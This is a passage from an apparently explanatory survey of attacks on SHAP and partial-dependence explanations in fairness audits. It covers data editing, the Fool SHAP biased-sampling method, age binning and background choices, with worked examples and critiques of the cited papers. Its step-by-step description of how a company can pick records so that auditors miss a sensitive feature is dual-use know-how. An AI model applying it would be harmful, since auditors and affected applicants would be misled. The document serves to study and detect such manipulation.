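In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) extended the genetic algorithm to SHAP. They attacked gradient-boosted tree models on the heart data and an apartment dataset, and concluded that an adversary can exploit how strongly SHAP values depend on the data distribution. The attack targeted global importance, but Baniecki and Biecek note in their later survey that fooling a global explanation can also change the explanations of individual predictions. This might make the manipulation easier to notice.

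Laberge and colleagues reported more detailed results in 2022, when they reran the genetic attack as a comparison for their own method. They tried to shrink the global Shapley value of a sensitive feature by editing the background data. They used four datasets: the Florida defendants, the Adult Income data, 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank, and crime figures for 1,994 US communities. For each dataset, they attacked random forests and boosted trees trained on five different splits.

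The attack did poorly. On the Adult Income data, the largest reductions were about 15%, even after two and a half hours of computation. On the bank and crime data, which have 20 and 98 features, statistical tests soon flagged the edited background. Laberge and colleagues suspect that the number of features was the cause, because a record with many columns is harder to edit while keeping it realistic. The model's output is unpredictable for records unlike anything in its training data, so the edited background may no longer have the same distribution of scores as the real one. When they plotted the edited records for the Florida defendants along the two directions in which the real data varies most, many fell outside the region where the real records lie.

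These results probably understate what editing can achieve. Laberge and colleagues were testing a rival to their own attack, and the version they ran had no term to keep the edited background close to the original. Adding one would avoid some of the edits that exposed the attack, but it would also limit how far the search could move the Shapley value.

### How far can a feature-effect plot move?

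PD is one of several plots that show a feature's effect, and some of the others avoid impossible combinations. Baniecki and colleagues compared three of these plots in their 2024 paper on robustness. Conditional dependence averages the model's outputs only over records whose value of the feature is close to v, so the effect at age 60 is computed from people aged about 60. Accumulated local effects (ALE) divides the feature's range into narrow bins. For the people in each bin, it moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages the change in output, then adds up these averages from left to right.

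The paper proves a limit on how much each plot can change. The limit for conditional dependence has the same form as the limit for PD in the previous section, but the total variation distance is measured only over the records near v. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, 50 of them for people aged about 60, and someone replaces 25 of those 50. This moves 2.5% of the weight in the whole dataset, so with outputs between 0 and 1 the PD at age 60 can change by at most 0.025. The conditional dependence at age 60 can change by up to 0.5, because the same replacement moves half the weight among people of about that age.

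The limit for ALE depends on how steep the model is:

change in ALE(v) ≤ 2L × (v − v_min) × largest total variation distance at any value of the feature

Here L is the model's steepest slope and v_min is the start of the curve. The limit grows from left to right because ALE adds up local changes, so errors in early bins carry over into later ones. If the output never changes by more than 0.01 per year of age and the distance is at most 0.1, the limit is 0.02 at ten years from the start and 0.08 at forty. The theorem does not cover decision trees, because their outputs jump and so have no largest slope.

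Real attacks were tested against these limits on neural networks trained on three datasets with only continuous features: 9,871 credit records, 768 patients tested for diabetes, and 5,000 artificial records. The targets were the effects of three features in each network (the least important, the most important and one in between), each at a low, a middle and a high value. The attacks edited only two other columns, either with random noise or with the 2021 genetic algorithm, which pushed the effect toward 0 or 1.

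On the diabetes data, the genetic algorithm could change the explanation drastically in most cases. On the artificial data, significant changes were often hard to achieve. Both models were neural networks, so the type of model is a poor guide to vulnerability without knowledge of the data and of what the model has learned. On average, PD was harder to manipulate than conditional dependence, which is consistent with conditional dependence averaging over fewer records at each point. An auditor who switches to conditional dependence to avoid impossible combinations of feature values may therefore get a plot that is easier to manipulate. The authors caution that their estimates of total variation distance and conditional effects are prone to error.

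The researchers did not test ALE on edited data. Instead, they changed the model by adding noise, layer by layer, to the weights of networks trained on six datasets. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less than the other two plots. The researchers count this as a failure, since an explanation should change when the model it describes has been scrambled. This result gives no reason to think that ALE would resist edited records.

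Nobody seems to have published a version of the PD attack that edits categorical features or penalises visible changes to the data. Later work has mostly taken other approaches. Xin and colleagues altered the model, and *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines ordinary choices about how to encode a feature. In their 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek found that existing defences did not clearly address attacks that poison the data behind an explanation. The obvious improvement for a company that wants to avoid detection is to select real records instead of inventing them.

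## How does choosing which records to share hide a feature?

A company can mislead an auditor with real, unaltered records if it controls which ones the auditor sees. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed how to do this for a fairness metric in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*. Three years later, Laberge, Hara and colleagues adapted the method to SHAP.

### Making a gap disappear

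In the 2019 scenario, a lender wants to prove it is fair without publishing all its data. It releases some of its records, each with the decision attached, and anyone can compute the demographic parity gap from them. The crude way to cheat is case-control sampling. The lender sorts its records into four bins (approved men, rejected men, approved women and rejected women) and draws as many from each as it needs to equalise the approval rates. It draws at random within each bin, so the published records may differ detectably from the full data. If it oversamples rejected men and they tend to be young, for example, the published men will be younger than the lender's male applicants overall, and someone who knows the usual ages may notice.

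Stealthily biased sampling takes the same number of records from each bin but gives every record its own probability of selection. The lender chooses these probabilities so that the sample as a whole resembles the full data as closely as possible.

Fukuchi and colleagues tested this on a simulated lender that approved women with incomes above 0.5 and men with incomes above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Incomes were spread evenly over the scale, so the lender approved 50% of women and 70% of men. From 1,000 applicants they selected 200, aiming for 60% approval in both groups. This required raising the share of men with incomes below 0.3 from 30% to 40%, and the share of women with incomes above 0.5 from 50% to 60%. These shifts are hard to detect in a sample of 200. A detector compared the selected incomes with those of 200 other applicants, using tests that wrongly flag about 5% of fair samples,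 and it flagged the biased samples about as often.

The lender had little freedom, though, because 60% was the only target that was safe from detection. Fukuchi and colleagues then simulated a lender that made random decisions, with a chance of approval that rose with income. For this lender, any target from 25% to 95% worked, because the data contained approved and rejected applicants with the same sex and income. The lender could swap one for the other without changing the distribution of any feature. Under a fixed rule, sex and income determine the decision, so a different mix of decisions requires a different mix of incomes. The attack on SHAP relies on a similar swap, between people who have the same score but different values of ψ (the sensitive feature's Shapley value against a single background record).

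In 2019, Fukuchi and colleagues also tested the method on real data, selecting 2,000 of 4,000 records of Florida defendants. In the selected records, COMPAS rated about 60% of both Black and white defendants as medium or high risk. Samples selected this way looked no more unusual than random ones when compared with a separate set of 1,278 defendants. The method also worked on the Adult Income data, selecting 2,000 of 20,000 records.

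The 2019 method did worse in later tests. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tried it on the Adult Income data against a supervisory authority that holds the full dataset and applies seven statistical tests. They measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher group's. Regulators often require at least 0.8, and the model's ratio was 0.30. Of 10,000 samples drawn with the 2019 method, five passed all seven tests, and the highest ratio among them was 0.47. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it always aims for perfect equality and a smaller improvement would be easier to hide. But their own methods, which can aim for less, reached only 0.54. A smaller initial gap was easier to hide, and on another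 census dataset about income they raised the ratio from 0.67 to as much as 0.95 without detection.

A company that wants to hide a large gap has to distort its sample a lot, and an authority with the full data will usually notice. The attack on SHAP avoids this problem because it leaves the gap in place and changes only how SHAP divides it among the features.

### The company's problem

In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor has seen that women score lower than men. The company must supply a sample of complete records from each sex so the auditor can compute global Shapley values, with the women as foreground and the men as background.

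Before sending anything, the company runs the same calculation on random samples and finds a large negative value for sex. It could bring that value closer to zero by sending men with low scores, because their scores would differ less from the women's. However, the auditor has every man's score and can compare the sample with the complete list. The company therefore needs a sample of men whose scores look typical but whose comparisons with the women attribute little of the difference to sex.

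The company could draw many random samples and send the most flattering one. Laberge and colleagues call this the brute-force method, and it is very inefficient. Suppose the men's ψ values average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over 200 randomly chosen men then has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The company would need to draw a few hundred samples to find one with an average of −0.08, and more than a trillion to find one with an average of −0.05.

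Changing the probabilities before drawing records is far more efficient. As an earlier section explained, the value of sex is a weighted sum of the ψ values, so the company can look for weights that bring this sum close to zero. It must also keep the scores looking typical, so it needs a way to measure how much the weights disturb them.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another, if moving a weight costs the weight times the distance it travels. Here the distance between two records is the difference between their scores:

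W = smallest possible sum over i and j of πᵢⱼ × |f(record i) − f(record j)|

πᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from record i to record j. The amounts leaving each record (including any that stays where it is) must add up to its original weight, 1/N, and the amounts arriving at each record must add up to its new weight. If a quarter of the weight moves from a man who scores 0.8 to a man who scores 0.6, W is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

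The total variation distance, by contrast, measures how much weight moves but not how far. In the earlier example of two men who both scored 0.5, the total variation distance was 0.4, but the Wasserstein distance between the scores was zero.

The average score also can't change by more than W. If W is 0.01, the men's average score under the new weights is within 0.01 of the true average, so the gap between the groups is nearly the same as before.

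### The trade-off between hiding and blending in

If the value of sex is negative to begin with, the company looks for the weights that minimize

−(w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w_N ψ_N) + λ × W

The sum in brackets is the Shapley value of sex, so the first part gets smaller as that value rises towards zero. The second part penalises changes to the distribution of scores, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If λ is very large, the company makes only changes that leave the distribution as it was. If λ is zero, it puts all the weight on the men with the most favourable ψ, whatever their scores.

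The credit union from the earlier section shows what happens in between. Its model was f = 0.1 + 0.4·s·h + 0.4·m, where s is 1 for men, h is 1 for homeowners and m is 1 for existing members. The applicant is again a woman with neither a home nor a membership, but the background now contains four men in equal numbers:

| Man | Score | ψ for sex | Original weight | Weight if λ is above 0.5 | Weight if λ is below 0.5 |
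|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither home nor membership | 0.1 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Home only | 0.5 | −0.2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Membership only | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Both | 0.9 | −0.2 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **Value of sex** | | | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| **W** | | | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Moving weight from the man with only a home to the man with only a membership adds no penalty, because they have the same score. The company therefore does this at any λ, which halves the value of sex. To bring that value to zero, the company must also move weight away from the man who scores 0.9. The nearest score with a better ψ is 0.5, so each unit of weight moved there brings the value of sex 0.2 closer to zero and adds 0.4λ to the penalty. This move is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.5. It also leaves evidence, since the men's average score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and nobody in the background scores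 0.9 any more.

The company does not know the best λ in advance, so it searches. In the procedure of Laberge and colleagues, called Fool SHAP, the company takes these steps:

1. It draws the sample of women at random, without cheating.
2. It computes ψ for every man in its data, using that sample of women as the foreground.
3. It starts with a large λ and finds the best weights.
4. It draws 100 trial samples of men with those weights and runs on each the statistical tests that it expects the auditor to use.
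5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with smaller values of λ. From all the weights that fail the tests in fewer than 10% of trials, it keeps those that bring the value of sex closest to zero.
6. It draws one final sample of men with the chosen weights and sends it to the auditor along with the sample of women.

The search in step 5 also prevents the attack from overshooting. If some of the ψ values are positive, a weak penalty can push the Shapley value of sex past zero and make the model appear to favour women, which the auditor might find odd.

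Step 4 makes the strong assumption, in the company's favour, that it can rehearse the audit. The company has to guess which tests the auditor will run, and weights that pass the tests it guessed may fail others.

### Why the search is fast

There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 records out of 10,000, so no company could try them all. Adjusting the weights is much easier, because weights can vary continuously and the objective has a simple form: the value of sex is a sum of weights times fixed numbers, and the transport cost is a sum of movements times fixed numbers. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve exactly.

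Laberge and colleagues proved that this linear program is also a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the lowest-cost way to send a quantity through a network. Each man has two nodes, one as a candidate for the new background and one as a member of the original data. N units flow from a source through the candidate nodes, at a cost of −ψ per unit, and then to the original nodes, at a cost per unit of λ times the difference between the two men's scores. Each original node sends exactly one unit to a sink. In the flow with the lowest total cost, each candidate's share of the N units is his new weight.

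Algorithms for minimum-cost flow run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the power is about 2.5, so doubling the number of records makes the running time between five and six times as long.

Fukuchi and colleagues used a similar network in 2019, but theirs fixed the number of records in each bin and allowed each record into the sample at most once. The published objective for Fool SHAP doesn't limit a record's weight. The best destination for one man's original weight therefore doesn't depend on where the others' weight goes, and a lot of weight can collect on a few people. In the table above, one of the four men ends up with 75%. A company that draws its sample from weights like these can select the same person more than once unless it takes care to avoid that.

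Both groups still had trouble with large datasets. In 2019 Fukuchi and colleagues found that the calculation became impractical above about 10,000 records. For the Adult data, they ran it on 30 random subsets of 4,000 records and averaged the weights. Laberge and colleagues did the same with five subsets of 2,000 records. Finding the weights took them between 30 seconds and three minutes.

*Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Yamamoto and Hara, 2025) presents a faster method for fairness metrics. The sliced distance replaces one comparison over many features with many comparisons along single directions, and each step of the search takes time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. On large datasets, the method was about ten times as fast as the original and produced samples of similar quality. A large dataset is therefore not much protection against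 this kind of selection. Fool SHAP's distance already takes little computation because it compares only scores, which lie along a single direction.

### What a comparison of scores misses

Fukuchi and colleagues measured the distance between records by their features, so their method was meant to preserve the mix of incomes, ages and so on. The penalty in Fool SHAP depends only on the scores. Laberge and colleagues designed it this way because the auditor has only the scores for the full population, so the company gains nothing by matching the features as well.

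This gives the company a lot of freedom in choosing records, because it can swap men who have the same score but different ψ values without changing the distribution of scores, however much their other features differ. In the table above, the share of homeowners among the men falls from 50% to 25% before that distribution changes.

How much of the value of sex the company can hide without changing the distribution of scores depends on how much ψ varies among people with about the same score. If every man who scores 0.5 has the same ψ, and likewise at every other score, the company can change the value of sex only by changing that distribution. If ψ varies widely at each score, the company may be able to hide most of the value while keeping the distribution the same.

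The company also benefits from leaving the scores alone, because the gap stays the same and any part of it no longer attributed to sex is attributed to other features. In one attack on the Adult data, sex went from having the most negative value of any feature to the sixth most negative. The auditor would see the gap it already knew about, with more of it attributed to features that the company had called legitimate.

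The auditor receives full records for the sample, and could check the share of homeowners or the mix of occupations. But it has no figures for the company's whole customer base to compare them with. It would need to get those figures from elsewhere, or know the population well enough to notice that the sample is unusual.

### A test on simulated hiring

Laberge and colleagues first tried the attack in 2022 on their simulated hiring data, with samples of 100 people from each sex. The data gives the sex, height and muscle mass of 6,000 applicants, plus two columns of random noise. Men average 177 cm and women 163 cm, and men also have more muscle at a given height. Nobody under 160 cm gets the job. Above that height, an applicant with 28 kg of muscle has a 50% chance, and more muscle raises that chance.

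The hiring rule ignores sex, but the trained model depended on it to some extent, presumably because sex is a proxy for muscle. The company therefore had a reason to hide this dependence.

Fool SHAP reduced the Shapley value of sex much more than brute force or the genetic algorithm, which edits records instead of selecting them. The scores in Fool SHAP's sample were also the closest of the three to the scores of all the men, and the auditor's tests did not flag it. The genetic algorithm reduced the Shapley value of sex to about 0.05 in magnitude before the tests flagged it. After about 90 rounds, the tests flagged every dataset it produced.

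### Forty-six attacks on real data

For the main experiment, Laberge and colleagues trained neural networks, random forests and boosted trees on the same four datasets they used to test the genetic attack, with the same five splits of each. Exact Shapley values for neural networks required too much computation on the two datasets with more than 15 features, so on those they attacked only the tree models, for which a faster algorithm exists. They carried out 46 attacks, with samples of 200 people (or communities) from each group.

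| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in average output | Models attacked | Median reduction in the sensitive feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Florida defendants) | Black and white defendants | 0.11 to 0.12 | All three types | About 90% |
| Marketing (Portuguese bank) | Customers aged 30 to 60 and all others | 0.10 to 0.11 | Forests and boosted trees | About 90% |
| Adult Income | Women and men | 0.19 to 0.20 | All three types | About 50% |
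| Communities (US crime figures) | Communities at least 90% white and all others | 0.50 to 0.54 | Forests and boosted trees | About 50% |

Fool SHAP beat both alternatives on every dataset. For a fair comparison, Laberge and colleagues gave the brute-force method as much time as Fool SHAP needed to find its weights. The genetic algorithm ran for up to 400 rounds, stopping early if the tests flagged its data ten times in a row. The tests consistently failed to catch Fool SHAP, but they examined only scores, which the attack is designed to preserve.

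The results also varied with how the data was split. On the Adult and Communities data, the typical reduction was about half, but the most successful attack achieved 90%. Laberge and colleagues attribute this partly to luck. A company that has already trained its model can't change its luck, but it can compute the reduction before it sends anything. If the reduction is too small, the company can abandon the attack and try to negotiate a different kind of audit.

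Laberge and colleagues do not explain why two of the datasets were so much easier than the others. The reason may be differences in how much ψ varies among records with similar scores, but the paper does not report that variation. The number of features is probably not the reason, since Marketing has 20 and Communities 98, yet COMPAS, one of the easy ones, has fewer than either.

It is also hard to say how large a reduction a company would need, because the audit scenario does not define how large a value is too large. A 90% reduction would shrink a value of −0.10 to −0.01, which could easily pass for noise in a sample of 200. A 50% reduction would leave −0.05, which a careful auditor might still object to. The auditor's response would depend largely on whether they looked at the value or at its rank among the features, because a halved value can drop several places.

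### Hiding several features at once

The basic attack targets a single feature, but an auditor may check several. In the Adult data, marital status and relationship are close substitutes for sex, since a category like "wife" reveals it. A company would therefore achieve little by hiding its model's use of sex if relationship still had a large value.

Laberge and colleagues proposed an extension that minimizes the combined size of several features' values. Each man then has a single number for his total effect on those features, so the objective keeps its form and the same algorithm solves it. They tried this on three random forests and three boosted-tree models trained on the Adult data, with sex, marital status and relationship as the sensitive features. All three features had large negative values before the attack. Afterwards, two had moved considerably closer to zero, while the third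 stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

Minimizing the total magnitude of several values can still increase one of them. If three values start at −0.06 each and end at −0.01, −0.02 and −0.07, their total magnitude falls from 0.18 to 0.10, but the third value's magnitude grows. An auditor who saw that value could still object.

Hiding sensitive features also becomes harder as the list of them grows, because fewer other features are left to absorb the Shapley values the company shifts away from them. Auditors could therefore add up the values for sex and its close substitutes and judge the total. Laberge and colleagues call their results on several features preliminary, and no larger study seems to have followed.

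### Would observational SHAP resist the attack?

Fool SHAP works only on interventional SHAP. Laberge and colleagues left the observational version for future work, and nobody seems to have published an attack on it since. There are reasons to think such an attack would be harder to build, but also reasons to doubt that observational SHAP is safe.

One obstacle is that the weighted-sum formula no longer holds. With unequal weights, the average output over the people who match the known features is

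(sum of wⱼ × f(record j) over matching records) / (sum of wⱼ over matching records)

The weights now also appear in the denominator, so the company can no longer compute a fixed ψ for each record and reuse it. A record's contribution depends on the weights of all the records that match it. The search is no longer a linear program, and the minimum-cost flow method does not apply.

Using observational SHAP would also require changing the audit, because the background must include both sexes. With women as the foreground and only men as the background, the calculation would need the average output for women from a dataset that contains no women.

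Nevertheless, observational values do depend on the data. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that a change in the data can even reverse the sign of a value for a feature that the model never uses. Take a lender's model with income and sex as inputs that ignores sex. The observational value of sex for a woman is then

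½ × (average score of women − average score of everybody)

The value is −0.05 in a dataset where women average 0.4 and everybody averages 0.5, but +0.05 in one where women average 0.6 and the overall average is the same, even though the model and the woman haven't changed. A company could use this effect on purpose, although Mohseni and colleagues studied malware detectors and did not consider a dishonest company.

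The company would have little success with such a simple model in the audit described above, because the formula contains only average scores, for women and for everybody, and the auditor already has every score. A model with more features gives the company more opportunity, because the observational value of sex then also depends on averages over smaller groups, such as people of the same age and occupation, and the auditor has no complete list of scores for those groups.

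Small groups are also easier to influence, which probably explains why Baniecki and colleagues found conditional dependence plots easier to manipulate than PD plots on average. Observational SHAP might be vulnerable for the same reason, but Baniecki and colleagues did not test it.

An auditor might still prefer the observational version as protection against a company that tampers with its model. In a 2023 experiment on artificial data, Lin and colleagues compared two models that behave differently only on unrealistic records, the kind of difference the scaffolding attack exploits. When the features were perfectly correlated, the two models had nearly the same observational Shapley values, while their interventional values could differ widely. But this protection depends on an accurate estimate of which combinations of features are realistic. If the audited party supplies the data for that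 estimate, it may find it easier to cheat through its choice of records, even though cheating through the model is harder.

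## Do ordinary encoding and background choices have the same effect?

A company would struggle to justify editing records, or selecting them with hidden weights, if an auditor discovered it. But an analyst's normal work also includes choices that affect an explanation, such as how to represent age and race, which records to use as the background, and how many to draw. If these choices can change a sensitive feature's apparent importance as much as an attack does, a company may not need the attack, and it can present a deliberate choice as a routine one.

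### Grouping ages into ranges

Analysts often replace exact ages with ranges or merge small racial categories, usually for reasons unrelated to an audit. Hyunseung Hwang and colleagues examined how this affects SHAP values in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, presented in June 2025. They argue that an auditor might prohibit selective sampling as an open manipulation, but that an analyst could legitimately group values.

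Suppose a lender's score is 0.1 plus 0.01 for every year of age. A 22-year-old applicant scores 0.32. The background consists of four people aged 28, 34, 46 and 60, whose average score is 0.52, so the SHAP value of age is 0.32 − 0.52 = −0.20. Grouping the five people into "under 50" and "50 and over", and replacing each age with the median age of its group, changes every age under 50 to 31 and raises the applicant's score to 0.41. Three of the four background records now have the same age as the applicant, so swapping in their ages doesn't change the score, and the SHAP value of age shrinks to about −0.07.

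This model has no interactions, which the reweighting attack on sex needed. Grouping works without them because it changes the sensitive feature's own column.

### A new model or the same one?

Hwang and colleagues used two datasets on residents of Virginia from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS). ACS Income has 46,144 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people, and the task is to predict who has public health insurance. All the models were boosted trees.

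In the sensitivity tests, the researchers grouped the ages into ranges and trained a new model on the grouped data. The fewer ranges they used, the less important age became. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings, and where it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. ACS Income has only eight features, but age could move 20 places because the researchers split each categorical feature into one column per category and ranked age against all of those columns.

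The sensitivity tests do not show that any explanation was wrong. A model trained on two age ranges receives the same age input for a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old, so it really does use age less.

In the more troubling attack tests, the researchers trained the model on exact ages, kept it fixed and changed only the records they passed to SHAP. In their main example, they divided the ages in ACS Income into 12 equal-width ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. For one person whom the model classed as a low earner, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in importance. (The paper calls this a fall of five positions, but it is four.) Both explanations agreed with the model's decision.

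One sentence in the description of the attack, that the model "will always be trained on data with the transformed feature", contradicts this account and would make the attack another retraining test. But the introduction, the experimental set-up and the caption to the example all describe a fixed model. The sentence probably belongs to the paper's general framework, in which the company also prepares the training data. The model must be fixed for the attack to show that the same decisions have two conflicting explanations.

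### Searching for the best boundaries

A company can also choose age ranges of unequal width. Hwang and colleagues searched for the boundaries that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. They ran 300 trials of Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, with boundaries between ages 17 and 94. On both datasets, the ranges they found generally made age look less important than exact ages did, and mostly less important than equal-width ranges did. The advantage shrank as the number of ranges grew, because the search had more boundaries to adjust.

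Race has no boundaries to move, so the researchers merged categories. When they put white and Black people in one category and everyone else in another, race fell far down the ranking on both datasets, and its importance on Public Coverage came close to zero. They suspect that being white is a strong signal for the model and that merging weakens it. An explanation that groups white and Black people together cannot show whether the model treats them differently, much as an all-female background cannot show an effect of sex. The researchers do not explain how they passed a merged category to a model trained on separate ones, so this result is harder to interpret than the one for age.

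### Is the fidelity measure strict enough?

To check whether an altered explanation still describes the model, Hwang and colleagues measured its fidelity, the share of people for whom the SHAP values still add up to the model's original decision. When searching for age boundaries, they required fidelity at least as high as equal-width ranges gave.

| Grouping | Fidelity, ACS Income | Fidelity, ACS Public Coverage |
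|---|---|---|
| Age, two ranges | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age, seven ranges | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Race, "white or Black" and "everyone else" | 98.1% | 98.0% |

These are the lowest figures for each feature on each dataset, except for the row with seven age ranges. Fidelity is a lenient measure, so the figures are less reassuring than they look. SHAP values account for the model's output on whatever record SHAP is given, so fidelity amounts to the share of people whose decision stays the same when the model is given the altered record. In the lending example, the 22-year-old counts as a success because the original score of 0.32 and the new score of 0.41 both lead to rejection. Only the 46-year-old counts as a failure, because the score drops from 0.56 to 0.41 and the approval becomes a rejection.

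More importantly, fidelity does not measure how the total is divided among the features, which is what the attack changes. An explanation that moved the whole contribution of age to occupation would still have a fidelity of 100%. Even by this lenient standard, 88.6% is not very high, because in a dataset the size of ACS Income it leaves about 5,300 people with explanations that add up to the wrong decision.

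An auditor who has everyone's real scores could apply a stricter test by checking that a person's SHAP values plus the average background score equal that person's real score, apart from rounding. In the example, the total is 0.41 instead of 0.32, which reveals the altered age. The test requires the auditor to match scores to individual records. It also cannot detect selective sampling, because the records in that attack are real and their values add up correctly.

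### Five runs, different reasons

Explanations also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. In January 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reported how much they change when an analyst runs SHAP again. The researchers trained five types of model on four datasets. They kept each model fixed and explained every test record five times, drawing a new random background of 100 records each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per test record.

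Disagreement was greatest for a transformer, a type of neural network:

| Dataset | Records | Pairs of runs with different top three features | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 24% | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% | 43% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, used to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, the top feature changed at least once over the five runs for 68% of people.

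The SHAP values changed much less than the rankings. By the researchers' measure of overall distance between two explanations, almost none of the pairs differed by more than a randomized benchmark. Small changes can reorder features whose values are close together. For one applicant in the German data, the model predicted a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. The four largest median SHAP values were between 0.038 and 0.055, and no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another.

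A company can therefore easily improve the explanation of a single decision by rerunning the explanation method, without altering a record or calculating any weights. If a sensitive feature comes first in half of all runs, the company needs two attempts on average to get a run in which it doesn't.

Observational SHAP reduced the variation somewhat but did not eliminate it. On the diabetes data with the transformer, the top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs, compared with 7.1% for interventional SHAP.

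### Does a larger background help?

Using a larger background makes explanations more stable, but the improvement is slow. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many records should cut the random error in each value to about a quarter, so the rankings improved less than the values should have. The researchers also cite a 2023 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 records. Larger backgrounds also take longer to run, and even with 100 records, one run on the 9,000 test borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

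When the researchers used all the training records as the background, the disagreement almost disappeared on the diabetes data. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks with most sampling methods. German Credit has 16 features, so the explainer evaluated only a random selection of the possible sets of known features. A larger background does not remove the resulting error.

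Summarising the background with cluster centres, as the SHAP library recommends for larger problems, gave nearly the same explanation every time. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those for the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random samples. An auditor who checks an explanation by running it again would therefore trust the one from cluster centres more than the one from random samples, even though it is less representative of the full background.

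A background of similar cases can also look like an improvement. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) explained unusual energy readings by comparing them with similar records instead of random ones. For a medical clinic, this reduced the variability of the SHAP values by about 36% with three versions of SHAP, but the results for a shop were mixed. The paper measured variability across different readings, but not across repeated runs on the same reading. SHAP values tend to shrink when the background resembles the case, so the lower variability may only reflect the change of background.

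Importance scores averaged over many records are more stable than the scores for one person. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a paper on cement-like materials made from slag, reports nearly the same mean absolute SHAP values and rankings with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background records. *φ-Table* (2025) varied the number of explained records and found stable rankings with as few as 50. Global rankings can be stable even when individual explanations are not, because averaging evens out some of the differences, and near-ties matter less if a few features clearly dominate the whole dataset. An auditor can therefore put more trust in an honestly computed global ranking than in the ranking for one rejected applicant.

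### The margin of error for a global Shapley value

For the global Shapley value, Laberge and colleagues worked out in 2022 how far a random sample is likely to be from the truth. With M records from each group, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[ (V_foreground + V_background) / M ]

V_foreground is the variance of the feature's SHAP values across the people in the foreground. V_background is the variance of ψ across the background records. There are two variances because both samples are random.

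The formula in the paper's appendix gives a margin half this size. It does not follow from the theorem cited for it, which gives the formula above when the two samples are the same size. An auditor who used the appendix formula would get a "95%" margin that contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.10 and the true value for sex is −0.10. With 200 records from each group, the margin is about 0.02, so most honestly drawn samples give a value between −0.12 and −0.08. With 100 from each group, it is about 0.03. Chance could therefore explain a reported value of −0.09, but not the −0.05 that the median attack on the Adult Income data would produce.

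The auditor does not know the true value, though, and the margin does not account for bias in the sample. If the company selects men so that the value comes out at −0.05, the auditor will calculate a margin around −0.05. That margin may even be narrower than for an unbiased sample, because selecting men with ψ near zero makes their ψ values more alike. In the credit-union example with four men, the most aggressive weights left only men whose ψ was exactly zero, so V_background was also zero.

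### When does the choice of reference data not matter?

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) write in *RelShap* that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as the training data and the full data have similar distributions. They mention Fool SHAP as a case where manipulation breaks this condition. They report no experiment to test this claim, but simple arithmetic shows when it holds.

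They compare two large datasets, one of which contains the other. Suppose a dataset has 45,000 records, 36,000 of them used for training, and a feature's ψ values for one person have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the split was random, using all the records as the background instead of only the training records typically changes the person's SHAP value by about 0.0002, which is negligible, as claimed. Replacing one random background of 100 records with another typically changes it by 0.014, about 60 times as much, even though both samples come from the same distribution. The claim therefore does not extend to the small backgrounds that people normally use.

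The answer also depends on what "similar" means. If the total variation distance is small, the limit on reweighting guarantees that the SHAP values change little. Weaker kinds of similarity, such as the matching scores in the first credit-union example, guarantee much less. Even when every SHAP value barely changes, the top feature can change if the largest values are close to each other.

The main experiments in *RelShap* show that the choice of method can change an explanation even when the data stays the same. Lee and colleagues propose a version of SHAP that rules out impossible combinations of features. In their example, a model rejects a 35-year-old's loan application. Ordinary SHAP ranks life stage as the most important feature, with a value of 0.23, partly because it creates 35-year-olds whose life stage is "older". When the new method excludes these combinations, the value for life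 stage is zero and age ranks first. Both calculations are exact and use the full background, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

A company can choose from many such methods. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. Some use zeros or averages, while others draw on real records, similar records or records that received a particular decision. The versions fell into families, and those within a family ranked features similarly. Rankings based on zeros did not match those based on real records.

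### Luck, convenience and manipulation

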